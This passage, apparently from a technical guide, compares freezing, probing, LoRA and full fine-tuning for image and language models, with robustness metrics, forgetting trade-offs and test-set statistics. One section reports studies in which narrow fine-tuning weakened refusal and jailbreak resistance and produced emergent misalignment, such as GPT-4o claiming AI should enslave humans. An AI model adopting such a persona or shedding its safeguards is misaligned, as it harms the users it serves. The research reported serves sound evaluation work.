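| Full fine-tuning | 70 | 48 | 46.2 | +1.8 | +4 |
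| Probe on a tenth of the images | 40 | 30 | 19.7 | +10.3 | −14 |

The worst classifier has the highest effective robustness. The 2020 paper therefore pairs effective robustness with relative robustness, τ(f′) = Acc_OOD(f′) − Acc_OOD(f), the change in OOD accuracy from a model f to its modified version f′ (the last column of the table). A useful intervention should make both measures positive. This seems to be hard with few training examples, as *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) found that interventions often failed to achieve both.

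Full fine-tuning is the best choice here for an agency that cares only about Africa, since its 48% accuracy is the highest. But effective robustness falls from 8.4 to 1.8, which means the fine-tuned network does little better in Africa than a network trained from scratch with the same North American accuracy would. Fine-tuning has therefore removed most of the extra robustness from pretraining.

Effective robustness has two further drawbacks. First, its value depends on the ID test set. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) showed that results can vary drastically with this choice when the models were trained on different data, and proposes using several ID test sets at once. Second, some authors use the name for the ratio Acc_OOD / Acc_ID, and the two definitions can disagree. On the line above, a model with 40% in North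 America and 24% in Africa has a ratio of 0.60 and an effective robustness of +4.3, while one with 70% and 45% has a higher ratio, 0.64, but a lower effective robustness, −1.2. In Ponnock's actual training runs, robustness rose with longer training by the ratio but fell by the original definition.

Few people with 3,000 images will train a set of reference networks. Robustness improvement (RI), which Hwang and colleagues defined for their benchmark ImageNet-RIB, needs only the pretrained and the fine-tuned model. Given n related datasets, they fine-tune on dataset i and average the change in accuracy on all the others:

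RI_i = 1/(n − 1) · Σ_{j≠i} (A_i^(j) − A_pre^(j))

A_pre^(j) is the pretrained model's accuracy on dataset j, and A_i^(j) is its accuracy on j after fine-tuning on i. If fine-tuning on sketches changes accuracy on cartoons from 60% to 66%, on viewpoint changes from 50% to 49% and on blurred photographs from 40% to 37%, the RI is (6 − 1 − 3)/3, or about +0.7. The average leaves out accuracy on the sketches.

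The mean robustness improvement (mRI) is the average of RI over every fine-tuning dataset i. For a Vision Transformer pretrained on ImageNet, full fine-tuning had an mRI of +1.3 in the benchmark, but RI ranged from −4.0 after fine-tuning on ImageNet-A to +5.9 on ImageNet-C. The mRI is therefore a poor guide to how fine-tuning on one particular dataset will affect a model's robustness.

### Weighing the new task against old abilities

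For language models, the usual worry is forgetting. Joshi and colleagues measure it alongside the improvement on the new task. With θ_base for the model before fine-tuning and θ_FT for the model after it, they define

- gain on the new task: Δ_L = Acc_new(θ_FT) − Acc_new(θ_base)
- change in prior abilities: Δ_R = Acc_prior(θ_FT) − Acc_prior(θ_base)
- joint utility: U = Δ_L + Δ_R

and choose the settings with the highest U on validation data. Acc_prior is the average over a set of general tests. The following results, averaged over three random seeds, are for Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, after SFT on ToolUse.

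| Learning rate, batch size | ToolUse | Prior abilities | Δ_L | Δ_R | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 41.24 | 64.97 | | | |
| 10⁻⁵, 16 | 66.32 | 63.54 | +25.08 | −1.43 | 23.65 |
| 5·10⁻⁵, 64 | 67.35 | 54.26 | +26.11 | −10.71 | 15.40 |

Selecting on ToolUse alone would favor the last row, gaining one point there and losing more than nine elsewhere. Joshi and colleagues also propose a rule with a forgetting budget, which picks the setting with the largest Δ_L among those where −Δ_R stays below a limit such as two points. This suits an application that can tolerate a fixed amount of forgetting.

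The sum gives a point on one new task the same weight as a point averaged over all the old ones, which is a choice. It can also hide large losses on individual abilities. For the bar exam, the SFT settings with the highest U gained 23.3 points and lost an average of 9.9 points over nine prior abilities. General-knowledge accuracy hardly changed, but the instruction-following score fell from 73% to 50%, and mathematics from 72% to 53%. The agency should look at each ability separately and set a separate limit for any that is indispensable.

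The general tests should include some that require free-form answers. At the highest learning rate that Joshi and colleagues tried, scores on such tests fell by roughly 20 to 49 points, while scores on tests with fixed answer options fell by only 3 to 8. In their experiments, neither the training loss nor the distance the weights had moved distinguished runs with severe forgetting from the rest.

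Testing every ability for every setting takes a lot of compute, but most abilities declined together. Joshi and colleagues used one task to pick three of the nine tests (general knowledge, mathematics, and refusal of harmful requests). On the other two tasks, selecting with these three led to the same settings as selecting with all nine.

### How many test items

In the ToolUse table, the setting with the larger gain is ahead by 1.03 points. With 97 items, that is an average difference of one answer between the two models.

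If a model answers a share p of N independent items correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/N). One of the ToolUse runs described by Joshi and colleagues ended at 64.26%. With N = 97, the standard error is √(0.643 × 0.357 / 97) = 0.049, or 4.9 points, and a 95% interval runs from about 55% to 74%. If two models are tested on separate sets of this size, the standard error of the difference is √2 times larger, so the gap must reach about 13.5 points to be significant at the 5% level. For a one-point gap to be significant, each model would need roughly 17,600 items.

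Noise of this size is also why the agency needs a separate set for the final report. Joshi and colleagues compared 21 combinations of learning rate and batch size for SFT. If 21 models each had a true accuracy of 64% and made independent errors on 97 items, the best would be expected to score about 73%. Models tested on the same items share some of their errors, which reduces this effect but does not eliminate it.

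Besides collecting more items, the agency can test both models on the same ones and count only those that exactly one model gets right. If model A alone is right on 7 of the 97 items and model B alone on 3, A leads by 4/97, or 4.1 points. The standard error is √(10 − 4²/97)/97, or 3.2 points, compared with 6.9 for an unpaired test. The lead is still not significant, but the paired test is more than twice as sensitive.

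Language models add another source of noise, because they can answer the same question differently each time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls this prediction noise and distinguishes it from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Averaging several answers per question reduces prediction noise but not data noise, while pairing the models' results by question mainly reduces data noise. For a programming test with 164 questions and models near 50%, the smallest detectable difference is about 11 points with neither technique, 8 with either one, and 2 to 4 with both.

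Training with several seeds shows how much the result depends on chance in training, but every seed is tested on the same items. The three seeds behind the 67.35% in the ToolUse table had a standard deviation of 0.59 points, which doesn't measure how the result would change with the other 97 questions that could have been in the test set. A report should state which uncertainty its error bars describe. NIST, the US standards agency, makes the same distinction in its *New Report*, a 2026 summary of its guidance on AI evaluation. "Benchmark accuracy" concerns only the items in the test set, while "generalized accuracy" concerns all similar items and needs wider intervals. The agency wants generalized accuracy because the images it needs to classify won't be the ones in its test set.

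Images of the same town are not independent samples, and neither are repeated answers to the same question. According to *evalci* (2026), standard errors that allow for repeated sampling of the same item can be more than three times the naive ones. If errors within groups of m images have correlation r, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. For 400 African images, 50 from each of eight towns, r = 0.1 gives a factor of 5.9, so the images carry about as much information as 68 independent ones. Adding more towns would help far more than adding more images per town.

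### Damaged features or a damaged head

If the fine-tuned network performs poorly in Africa, the fix depends on whether the features or the head caused the problem. If fine-tuning damaged the features, the network needs retraining with smaller changes to the backbone. If the head no longer suits the features, the agency can replace it in minutes. To tell which, the agency should set aside some labelled African images, separate from those it uses to choose settings and for the final report.

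Kumar and colleagues compared the features of the same images before and after fine-tuning, which measures how far the features moved but not whether the change did harm. The agency can test for harm more directly by training one new head on the pretrained features of the African images and another on the fine-tuned features, then comparing the two heads on African images that neither has seen. If the head trained on the fine-tuned features does at least as well, fine-tuning has not made the features worse for Africa, and the old head is probably the problem.

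Even so, a single head may not fit both continents. In the earlier example with three weights, fine-tuning ended with features of 0.90 for the training input and 0.80 for the unseen one, whose correct outputs are 0.6 and 0.8. A separate head for each input fits perfectly, but the best single head, about 0.81, predicts 0.73 and 0.65, with errors of 0.13 and 0.15. So the agency should also fit one head to images from both continents. Fine-tuning has distorted the features if separate heads do well on them but the joint head does clearly worse than a joint head fitted to the pretrained features.

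Mai and colleagues ran tests of this kind in 2024 on classifiers fine-tuned on only some of the categories they could already classify. They evaluated the features with a nearest-class-mean classifier, which does not use the network's head. It averages the features of held-out images in each category and assigns a new image, with its features scaled to length one, to the category with the closest average. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, this method's accuracy on the categories left out of fine-tuning rose from 32.5% before fine-tuning to 50.5% after, while the accuracy of the network's own head on those categories fell from 23.8% to 3.5%.

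To find the fault, they split each prediction into two steps: whether an image belongs to the absent group at all, and which category within that group it shows. The network still did the second step well and failed only the first, which is why adding one constant, γ, to the score of every absent category helps so much. Since nobody has images of those categories during fine-tuning, Mai and colleagues estimated γ from the fine-tuning data in two ways:

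| ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch | Fine-tuned categories (%) | Absent categories (%) | All (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 23.5 | 23.8 | 23.6 |
| Fine-tuned | 81.3 | 3.5 | 43.3 |
| γ from the average gap in scores | 80.3 | 30.5 | 55.9 |
| γ from treating some known categories as absent | 60.1 | 54.0 | 57.1 |
| Fine-tuned on all categories | 72.4 | 69.8 | 71.1 |

The first correction recovers more than the lost accuracy, with almost no drawback. The second lowers accuracy on the fine-tuned categories by 21 points, and on another group of datasets it lowered overall accuracy from 62.8% to 57.4%. Neither matches training on every category, so the scores caused most of the problem but not all of it.

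These results came from plain stochastic gradient descent. With optimisers such as Adam, the features held up only at small enough learning rates. The benefit also shrank when the fine-tuning data covered few categories, or when the absent categories were very different from those in the data, such as vehicles after training on animals. The pretrained model could already classify the absent categories, which is true of the agency's 62 categories only if the agency uses a head built from CLIP's text encoder or something similar.

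### Testing conduct as well as competence

For a language model that people will talk to, the prior abilities tested should include refusing harmful requests and resisting attempts to bypass its safeguards. Joshi and colleagues included both in their nine tests. After the bar-exam fine-tuning described above, the score for refusing harmful prompts fell from 77.2% to 65.2%, and the score for resisting bypass attempts fell from 21.5% to 10.7%, although the training data contained only legal questions and explanations.

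Fine-tuning on narrow data can also change how a model behaves on unrelated subjects. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026, first released in 2025), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, and the model began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as that AI should enslave humans. It did so in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and in 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). When the same code was described as being for a security course, the effect largely disappeared, so the code alone does not explain it. Other data can have a stronger effect. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data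 raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. One explanation is that the pretrained model already contains a representation of a harmful character, which fine-tuning strengthens. In the persona-subspace paper, removing a few directions from the network's activations throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, which supports this explanation.

Measures of misalignment after fine-tuning need to account for coherence, because a model that has merely become incoherent also gives strange answers. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models, each fine-tuned on 13 datasets, on 3,202 items. They compared every model with its own state before fine-tuning, excluded items on the subject of the training data, and scored coherence separately. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control model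 on the same prompts with good answers. The controls showed almost no misalignment, which suggests that the bad answers caused it, rather than the prompts or fine-tuning itself. Because models with the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in different ways, they report eight separate scores, including deception, flattery and discrimination.

A small probe set can easily miss the misalignment because it is broad but uneven. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the activations a question produces in the model before fine-tuning partly predict how misaligned its answer will be afterwards. If that holds up, developers could use those activations to choose, before training, which questions to test most heavily.

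## Freeze or update: evidence from image models

Once the mapping agency has its baselines and test sets, it must decide whether to train only a new head or to update the backbone as well. Published comparisons on images disagree about which works better. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how well the pretrained features suit the task, how far the images the model is used on differ from the fine-tuning images, and how many labelled examples there are.

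### Ten shifted test sets

In 2022, Kumar and colleagues ran an experiment to check their theory that also directly compares freezing the pretrained network with updating it. They trained on six datasets and tested on ten shifted ones. FMoW, Living-17, and ImageNet with four of its variants appeared earlier. CIFAR-10 contains tiny photographs in ten categories, such as dogs and airplanes. Entity-30 is like Living-17 but has 30 broad categories, such as fruit and insects. In DomainNet, the training images are sketches, and the test images are photographs, clip art and paintings of the same objects.

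For full fine-tuning, they tried six learning rates and used ID validation images to choose the rate and the stopping point. They used the same images to choose the probe's regularisation strength, and never used shifted images to make any choice. They averaged three runs of each configuration, except on ImageNet, which is so much larger that they tried only three learning rates and ran each once. The table gives accuracy in percent, sorted by the probe's lead on shifted data.

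| Fine-tuning data | Shifted test data | ID: fine-tuning / probe | OOD: fine-tuning / probe | Probe's OOD lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 97.3 / 91.8 | 92.3 / 82.7 | −9.6 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 81.7 / 79.7 | 71.5 / 69.7 | −1.8 |
| Entity-30 | Other subclasses | 93.6 / 90.6 | 60.7 / 63.2 | +2.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL | 97.3 / 91.8 | 82.4 / 85.1 | +2.7 |
| Living-17 | Other subclasses | 97.1 / 96.5 | 77.8 / 82.2 | +4.4 |
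| FMoW, North America | Africa and Europe | 56.5 / 49.1 | 32.0 / 36.6 | +4.6 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | 81.7 / 79.7 | 40.5 / 46.4 | +5.9 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-A | 81.7 / 79.7 | 27.8 / 45.7 | +17.9 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-R | 81.7 / 79.7 | 52.4 / 70.6 | +18.2 |
| DomainNet, sketches | Photographs, clip art, paintings | 84.5 / 89.4 | 55.5 / 79.7 | +24.2 |
| Average | | 85.1 / 82.9 | 59.3 / 66.2 | +6.9 |

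Fine-tuning won by about two points on in-distribution images, and probing won by about seven on shifted ones. The seven-point average depends heavily on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and DomainNet, where probing led by 18 to 24 points. Its average lead on the other seven shifted test sets was 1.2 points. The ten results are also not independent, since four come from one ImageNet model and two from the CIFAR-10 models. The shifted test sets where fine-tuning won are the most informative, because they show when updating helps.

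### How well the features suit the task

Fine-tuning overtook probing on the shifted Living-17 images when Kumar and colleagues switched to a weaker backbone. The table gives the numbers for both backbones, which were pretrained on unlabelled photographs using MoCo-v1 and its successor, MoCo-v2.

| Backbone | ID: fine-tuning / probe | OOD: fine-tuning / probe |
|---|---|---|
| MoCo-v2 | 97.1 / 96.5 | 77.8 / 82.2 |
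| MoCo-v1 | 96 / 92 | 71 / 66 |

The weaker features cost the probe 16 points on the unfamiliar animals and cost fine-tuning only 7.

ImageNet accuracy is not always a good guide to feature quality, though. Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, trained 16 convolutional networks on ImageNet and transferred each to 12 other datasets, once with the backbone frozen and once with every weight updated. When they trained all the networks with the same settings, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and average accuracy with the backbone frozen was 0.99. With the networks that people could download at the time, the correlation was not statistically significant.

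They traced the difference to four details in the training recipe of one family of networks, including label smoothing, which trains towards slightly softened labels, and dropout, which switches off random features during training. These details changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one point but lowered the average accuracy of probes by about as much as the gap between the best and worst networks in the study. After fine-tuning, they made little difference. The agency therefore learns more about a backbone's features by fitting a probe to its own images than by comparing ImageNet scores.

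Another check is how much fine-tuning improves accuracy on ID images. On Living-17 with MoCo-v2, fine-tuning gained 0.6 points over the probe, so the frozen features already contained nearly everything the task needed. On FMoW, the probe reached only 49.1% and fine-tuning gained 7.4 points. The OOD ranking was also least stable on FMoW. Probing led with settings chosen on ID images, but fine-tuning led by three points with settings chosen on OOD images.

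### How large the shift at test time is

The two CIFAR-10 rows isolate the effect of the test data, because the same trained networks produced both. CIFAR-10.1 closely replicates CIFAR-10's collection procedure, and fine-tuning led by 9.6 points on it, compared with 5.5 points on CIFAR-10. STL is a separate dataset with almost the same categories, and there the probe led by 2.7 points. The ImageNet results follow the same pattern. Fine-tuning led by 2.0 points on ImageNet and by 1.8 points on ImageNetV2, another close replica. The same fine-tuned network trailed the probe by 6 to 18 points on sketches, artistic renditions and the photographs that earlier classifiers got wrong.

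The probe's own loss of accuracy doesn't show which shifts are dangerous for fine-tuning, though it would be a convenient test because a probe takes minutes to fit. The probe lost 9.1 points on CIFAR-10.1 and only 6.7 on STL, while fine-tuning lost 5.0 and 14.9. Likewise, the probe lost 10.0 points on ImageNetV2 and 9.1 on ImageNet-R, while fine-tuning lost 10.2 and 29.3. The harmless and harmful shifts differ in how people gathered the images.

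If an agency will classify more images of the same regions from the same satellites, its shift is like that in CIFAR-10.1, and updating the pretrained weights will probably help. Moving to another continent is more like the shifts in Living-17 or FMoW, where the probe had a real but small lead, so the agency has to check whether that lead holds on labelled African images.

### How many examples there are

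The training sets in this experiment were large, so a shortage of data cannot explain why probing was more accurate under shift. DomainNet is the only dataset on which probing was also more accurate ID, by 89.4% to 84.5%, and Kumar and colleagues suggest that its roughly 20,000 sketches may have been too few. But FMoW's training set is about the same size, and fine-tuning was 7.4 points more accurate ID there. Feature quality may explain the difference, since the probe classified 89% of sketches correctly but only 49% of satellite images, which left fine-tuning more room to improve on FMoW.

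Kornblith and colleagues used datasets closer in size to those most people have, with 2,040 to 75,750 training images and 20 to 5,000 per class. They tuned the learning rate and weight decay on validation images, then tested on held-out images from the same dataset. Fine-tuning beat the probe in 179 of 192 combinations of network and dataset. Averaged over the networks, it was significantly better on every dataset except Caltech-101, a collection of object photographs. The gains were generally larger on larger datasets, but substantial even on the smallest, which had 20 photographs of each of 102 kinds of flower.

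With still fewer examples, the probe can do better than fine-tuning. Kumar and colleagues took the threshold mentioned earlier, about 30 examples per class, from the same work. The agency has about 48 images per category, so by this measure fine-tuning should do better on new North American images. But the threshold comes from convolutional networks pretrained only on ImageNet. A current backbone with better features makes the probe more accurate, so fine-tuning may need more examples to overtake it.

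A backbone can be updated without updating every weight. *Adapting Multimodal Foundation Models for Few-Shot Learning* (Narasinghe and Thayasivam, 2025) compares probing with LoRA on CoCa, a model trained to match images with text and to write captions. The comparison uses 100 categories of everyday photographs and 2,000 test images. The paper also tests a method that needs no further training. It averages the image features of each class, mixes in the text features of the class name and picks the closest class for a new image. The table shows each method's best accuracy, in percent.

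| Images per class | Linear probe | LoRA | No training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 87.45 | 92.15 | 91.05 |
| 5 | 91.40 | 93.15 | 91.05 |
| 10 | 92.45 | 94.35 | 91.95 |
| 20 | 93.25 | 95.25 | 92.85 |

LoRA scored highest at every dataset size, but at three images per class most of its lead over the probe comes from the probe doing badly, since the method without training came within 1.1 points of LoRA. LoRA also needed strong data augmentation, such as random crops and recolouring. Without it, the model soon classified every training image correctly but scored one to three points lower on test images, about equal to LoRA's lead over the probe at five or more images per class. Narasinghe and Thayasivam tuned the settings for each size but describe no validation images separate from the test pool, so the scores may be too high. The photographs also resemble CoCa's training images, so the experiment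 tests LoRA with little data but not under shift.

### Medical images from a single source

Medical imaging is a good test of these conditions because experts have to label the images, which keeps datasets small, and scanners and staining differ between hospitals. In *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 705 studies that adapted a pretrained model to medical images, 473 of which contained a controlled comparison. They found no consistent ranking among frozen backbones, partial updates and full fine-tuning.

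These studies support only limited conclusions. Only 173 of them (24.5%) had confirmed tests on data from an independent source, and the reviewers rated none as strong evidence. The reviewers also excluded studies that only trained a head on frozen features, so frozen backbones appear mainly as baselines. Updating the same backbone can help in one study and hurt in another. According to the review, Chakrapani and colleagues updated the top four blocks of RETFound, a model for retinal images, and raised its AUC from 0.987 to 0.997. Nouyed and colleagues updated its last two blocks and lowered its accuracy from 86.8% to 77.1%. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking of cases.

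The clearest gains from updating come from studies that train and test on the same collection of images. In *Are Natural Domain Foundation Models Useful for Medical Image Classification?*, Palés Huix, Ganeshan and colleagues (2023) applied eight backbones pretrained on ordinary images to retinal photographs, mammograms, skin lesion images and chest X-rays. They tried four learning rates and repeated each experiment five times. With a linear head, updating the backbone beat freezing it in all 32 combinations of backbone and dataset.

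They also tried a frozen backbone with a large trainable transformer on top, in place of the linear head. The results for DINOv2, the strongest backbone overall, show that much of the benefit did not require changing the backbone:

| Dataset and measure | Images | Frozen, linear head | Frozen, transformer on top | Updated, linear head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal photographs, kappa | 3,662 | 0.881 | 0.901 | 0.909 |
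| Mammograms, AUC | 10,239 | 0.905 | 0.945 | 0.966 |
| Skin lesions, recall | 25,331 | 0.569 | 0.790 | 0.859 |
| Chest X-rays, AUC | 224,316 | 0.722 | 0.798 | 0.812 |

Kappa measures agreement with the correct severity grade beyond chance. The transformer on top recovered between 66% and 84% of the gain from updating. It uses the features of every image patch, whereas the linear head on DINOv2 uses one summary vector. A linear probe can therefore do poorly because its head cannot use information that the backbone does contain. *Advancements in Medical Image Classification through Fine-Tuning Natural Domain Foundation Models* (2025) compares seven backbones, including AIMv2 and SAM2, on the same four collections. A richer head again beat a linear one on frozen backbones, and updating the backbone brought substantial further gains with either head.

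All of these datasets have far more than 30 images per class on average, and neither comparison involved images from an outside hospital. The results therefore agree with those of Kornblith and colleagues and do not conflict with the losses under shift that Kumar and colleagues found.

### Fewer labelled scans

In *Foundation model for cancer imaging biomarkers*, Pai, Bontempi and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of having fewer labels. They pretrained a backbone on 11,467 lesions in CT scans, then trained it to recognise which of eight body sites a lesion came from. The labelled lesions came from the same collection as the pretraining data, so the features should have suited the task well.

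With all the training data, full fine-tuning reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the per-class accuracies) of 0.804 (95% interval 0.775 to 0.835), and a linear classifier on the frozen features reached 0.779 (0.750 to 0.810). The intervals overlap. Pai and colleagues then cut the training set to 2,526, 1,010 and 505 lesions. The linear classifier on frozen features still significantly outperformed every competing pretrained model at all three sizes. The fine-tuned model's performance fell further, and it no longer significantly outperformed them at 1,010 or 505 lesions.

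The results were similar on a second task, classifying lung nodules as malignant or benign. The fine-tuned version still beat all competitors with 254 training nodules, but its performance dropped sharply at 101. Pai and colleagues compared both versions with other models but not with each other, so these results don't show the dataset size at which freezing becomes better. They do suggest that the number of examples needed to fine-tune safely varies by task. The first task had 1,010 lesions over eight sites, or about 126 per class, well above the 30 that were enough on photographs.

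Pai and colleagues also trained models on 291 lung cancer patients to predict two-year survival and tested them on two independent groups. The frozen features reached an AUC of 0.638 on a group of 420 patients and 0.653 on a group of 133, where they outperformed all the other models. Both scores are modest, and few of the differences in the smaller group were significant.

### Images from a new hospital

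Enda, Oda and colleagues (2025) test updating under shift more directly in *Transfer Learning Strategies for Pathological Foundation Models*. They trained on microscope images from 254 cases at a hospital in Hokkaido to distinguish five kinds of brain tumour and normal tissue, then tested on 698 cases from EBRAINS, an outside collection. Their backbones ranged from networks pretrained on ordinary photographs to UNI, a Vision Transformer pretrained on tissue images. The scores are macro recall, the share of cases identified correctly in each class, averaged over the classes.

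| Backbone | Pretraining images | Local: updated / frozen | Outside: updated / frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-RS 50 | Photographs | 0.85 / 0.36 | 0.62 / 0.29 |
| ViT-L | Photographs | 0.83 / 0.83 | 0.64 / 0.64 |
| CTransPath | Tissue | 0.88 / 0.87 | 0.68 / 0.69 |
| UNI | Tissue | 0.87 / 0.88 | 0.71 / 0.75 |

The better a frozen backbone did on the outside cases, the less it gained from updating, and UNI lost four points. The two MoCo backbones show the same pattern. The ResNet row probably exaggerates the trend. Enda and colleagues trained all probes at one fixed learning rate without tuning it, so ResNet's score of 0.36 may reflect a badly trained head as much as bad features. The learning rate for updating was also fixed, and a lower one might have preserved more of UNI's outside performance.

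The damage to UNI was also uneven across tumour types. The updated model's recall on IDH-mutant astrocytoma was 0.34, compared with 0.59 for the frozen model. On oligodendroglioma, which looks similar, the updated model's recall was slightly higher, at 0.59 to 0.52, but the difference was not significant. The training set contained only 26 cases of IDH-mutant astrocytoma and 24 of oligodendroglioma. A shifted boundary between two rare, similar classes would produce this pattern even with intact features. Enda and colleagues could have distinguished this from distorted features by fitting new heads to outside cases, but they did not. The gap in accuracy across all cases is small. The frozen model classified 479 of the 698 cases correctly and the updated model 470, a difference of 1.3 points, while the standard error of either accuracy is about 1.8.

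Enda and colleagues also varied how many image patches they took from each patient. Going from 10 to 500 patches raised the frozen UNI model's recall on local cases by 0.044 but did not help the updated model on outside cases, where recall fell by 0.008. More patches from the same 254 patients add little information about other hospitals.

### Where updating wins despite the shift

Updating a pretrained network can work better than freezing it, even on shifted data. In *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification*, Ammeling, Ganz and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on one of five human and canine tumour types to tell dividing cells from lookalikes, then tested them on the other four. Linear probes on frozen pathology backbones reached an AUC of 0.61 to 0.66 on the unfamiliar tumours. After LoRA fine-tuning, the three best backbones reached 0.85 to 0.88, almost as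 high as on the tumour type they were trained on.

LoRA also outscored the probes when labels were scarce. Ammeling and colleagues trained both on 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 100% of the available data from two datasets, and LoRA's pooled scores were significantly higher at every size. The larger dataset has 72,845 labelled cells, so 0.1% of it is at most 73 cells.

The explanation is probably feature quality. An AUC of 0.61 is not far above guessing, so a linear head could not reliably recognise dividing cells across tumour types from the frozen features. These backbones learned from whole patches of tissue, in which one cell's chromosomes are a small detail. Telling brain tumours apart depends more on the overall look of the tissue, which may be why UNI's frozen features did so well for Enda and colleagues.

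But the LoRA models and the probes also differed in their training data. Only for LoRA did Ammeling and colleagues vary the colours, sharpness and orientation of the images and add random patches of tissue as further negative examples. Varying the colours in particular could help with tissue from other laboratories, so some of the gap may come from this difference. The probes' published scores on the two full datasets are also identical to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error, but the scores on unfamiliar tumours come from a separate experiment.

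Banerjee, Weiss and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning and Vision Foundation Models for Atypical vs. Normal Mitosis*, studied a harder version of the problem, separating normal from abnormal cell division. They trained on 3,720 dividing cells from breast cancer. On held-out cells, Virchow2, a pathology backbone, had the highest balanced accuracy after LoRA, 0.81. A Swin Transformer pretrained on ordinary photographs, with every weight updated, matched its AUC of 0.90. The best balanced accuracies on two outside datasets were 0.78 and 0.77, so accuracy need not collapse when hospitals and tumour types change. Banerjee and colleagues used full fine-tuning only on networks pretrained on photographs, and probing and LoRA only on pathology backbones, so their results cannot show whether full fine-tuning would have damaged the pathology backbones' features.

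### Which option to choose

Most of the evidence against updating concerns full fine-tuning from a new head, so it is weaker evidence against gentler updates. LoRA did well on the cell images, and LP-FT had the highest average accuracy, both ID and OOD, in Kumar and colleagues' experiment.

The agency has about 48 images per category and a large shift at test time, and it does not know how good its backbone's features are for land use. It already has a probe as a baseline, so it should try updating the backbone and keep the update only if it beats the probe on the African images set aside for choosing settings. If it had no African labels, the table below would give the best available guess.

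| Condition | Option the evidence favours | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Test images from the same source as the fine-tuning images, and well over 30 examples per class | Update | Strong. Full fine-tuning won 179 of 192 comparisons by Kornblith and colleagues and all 32 by Palés Huix and colleagues. |
| Features that suit the task, and a large shift at test time | Freeze, if the alternative is full fine-tuning | Moderate. Probing won on 8 of 10 test sets for Kumar and colleagues, often narrowly, and on one outside collection for Enda and colleagues. |
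| Features that suit the task poorly, with or without a shift at test time | Update | Moderate. The MoCo-v1 result covers one dataset, and in the LoRA result of Ammeling and colleagues the training data differed too. |
| Fewer than about 30 examples per class, and no shift at test time | Freeze, or use LoRA with strong augmentation | Weak. The threshold comes from older networks, Pai and colleagues compared the two options only indirectly, and the LoRA result of Narasinghe and Thayasivam covers one dataset. |
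| Few examples, features that suit the task, and a large shift at test time | Freeze | Weak. The evidence is 254 patients in one study and 291 in another, and neither group varied the number of patients under shift. |
| Features of middling quality, and a large shift at test time | Try both | Undecided. On FMoW, the winner depended on which images determined the settings. |

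## Prompt or update: evidence from language models

Adapting an image network with its pretrained weights frozen means training a new head on the existing features. A language model already has a head that works for any text, so the usual way to adapt it without changing its weights is to put the examples or facts in the prompt.

Suppose the mapping agency also wants a language model to turn written site reports into land register entries, and it has 300 reports with finished entries. The model has to follow a format, since every entry has the same layout, and use a skill, since choosing the land-use category means applying the agency's own rules. Some entries also depend on facts found nowhere else, such as which company owns a given plot. Experiments on format, skills and new facts have given quite different answers about whether to update the weights.

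### Two routes for the same examples

In-context learning puts some of the reports and their entries in the prompt, followed by the new report. The model continues the text, so its answer y comes from the distribution p(y | x₁, y₁, …, x_k, y_k, x), where x is the new report and the pairs (x_i, y_i) are the examples. The weights don't change, and the attention layers can retrieve information from anywhere in the prompt as the model writes each word. But the agency has to include the examples with every new report, and accuracy can drop when the prompt gets very long.

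Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same pairs as training data. Each step raises the probability of the words in a finished entry, given the words before them. Afterwards the prompt can be short, but a fact or rule helps only if the model has learned it in a form it can use when a question is worded differently.

### Reversed facts and simple inferences

*The Reversal Curse* (2023) showed how narrow that stored form can be. After training on sentences that gave an invented person's one-line description before the name, a GPT-3 model with 350 million parameters completed 99.9% of the descriptions with the right name, but it never produced the right description when given a name. When the prompt contained the sentence, GPT-3 models of four sizes reversed it 97% to 100% of the time.

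The asymmetry comes from the loss. Training on "the director of this film is Daphne Barrington" raises the probability of the name after the description, but the loss has no term for the probability of the description after the name.

In that test, the prompt contained the one sentence that the question needed. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, made a closer comparison by giving Gemini 1.5 Flash a whole training set, either in the prompt or through fine-tuning. They used invented facts so that pretraining could not have supplied the answers, and scored the model on multiple-choice questions.

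| Training data | Held-out questions | Prompt compared with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 3,600 sentences about fictional celebrities | The name that fits a description | Prompt almost perfect, fine-tuning near zero |
| 100 comparisons between made-up things, each in ten examples | The same comparison reversed | Prompt ahead by a smaller margin |
| 69 pairs of premises, such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." | The conclusion | Prompt far ahead, fine-tuning above chance |
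| 2,200 short documents about 110 made-up categories | Reversals and conclusions | Prompt moderately ahead |
| The same documents | Categories for which training gave only the parent category | Both weak |

The fine-tuned model's near-zero accuracy was below the 25% expected from guessing among four names. The model always preferred wrong names that had appeared as the words to predict in training, whatever the description said.

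Fine-tuning did better on reversals in the set of documents, where other sentences could support the reversed fact. If the training data include both "birds include eagles" and "eagles have wings", the model can also use the second fact to infer that eagles are birds. An agency's real documents probably resemble this set more than a list of isolated sentences.

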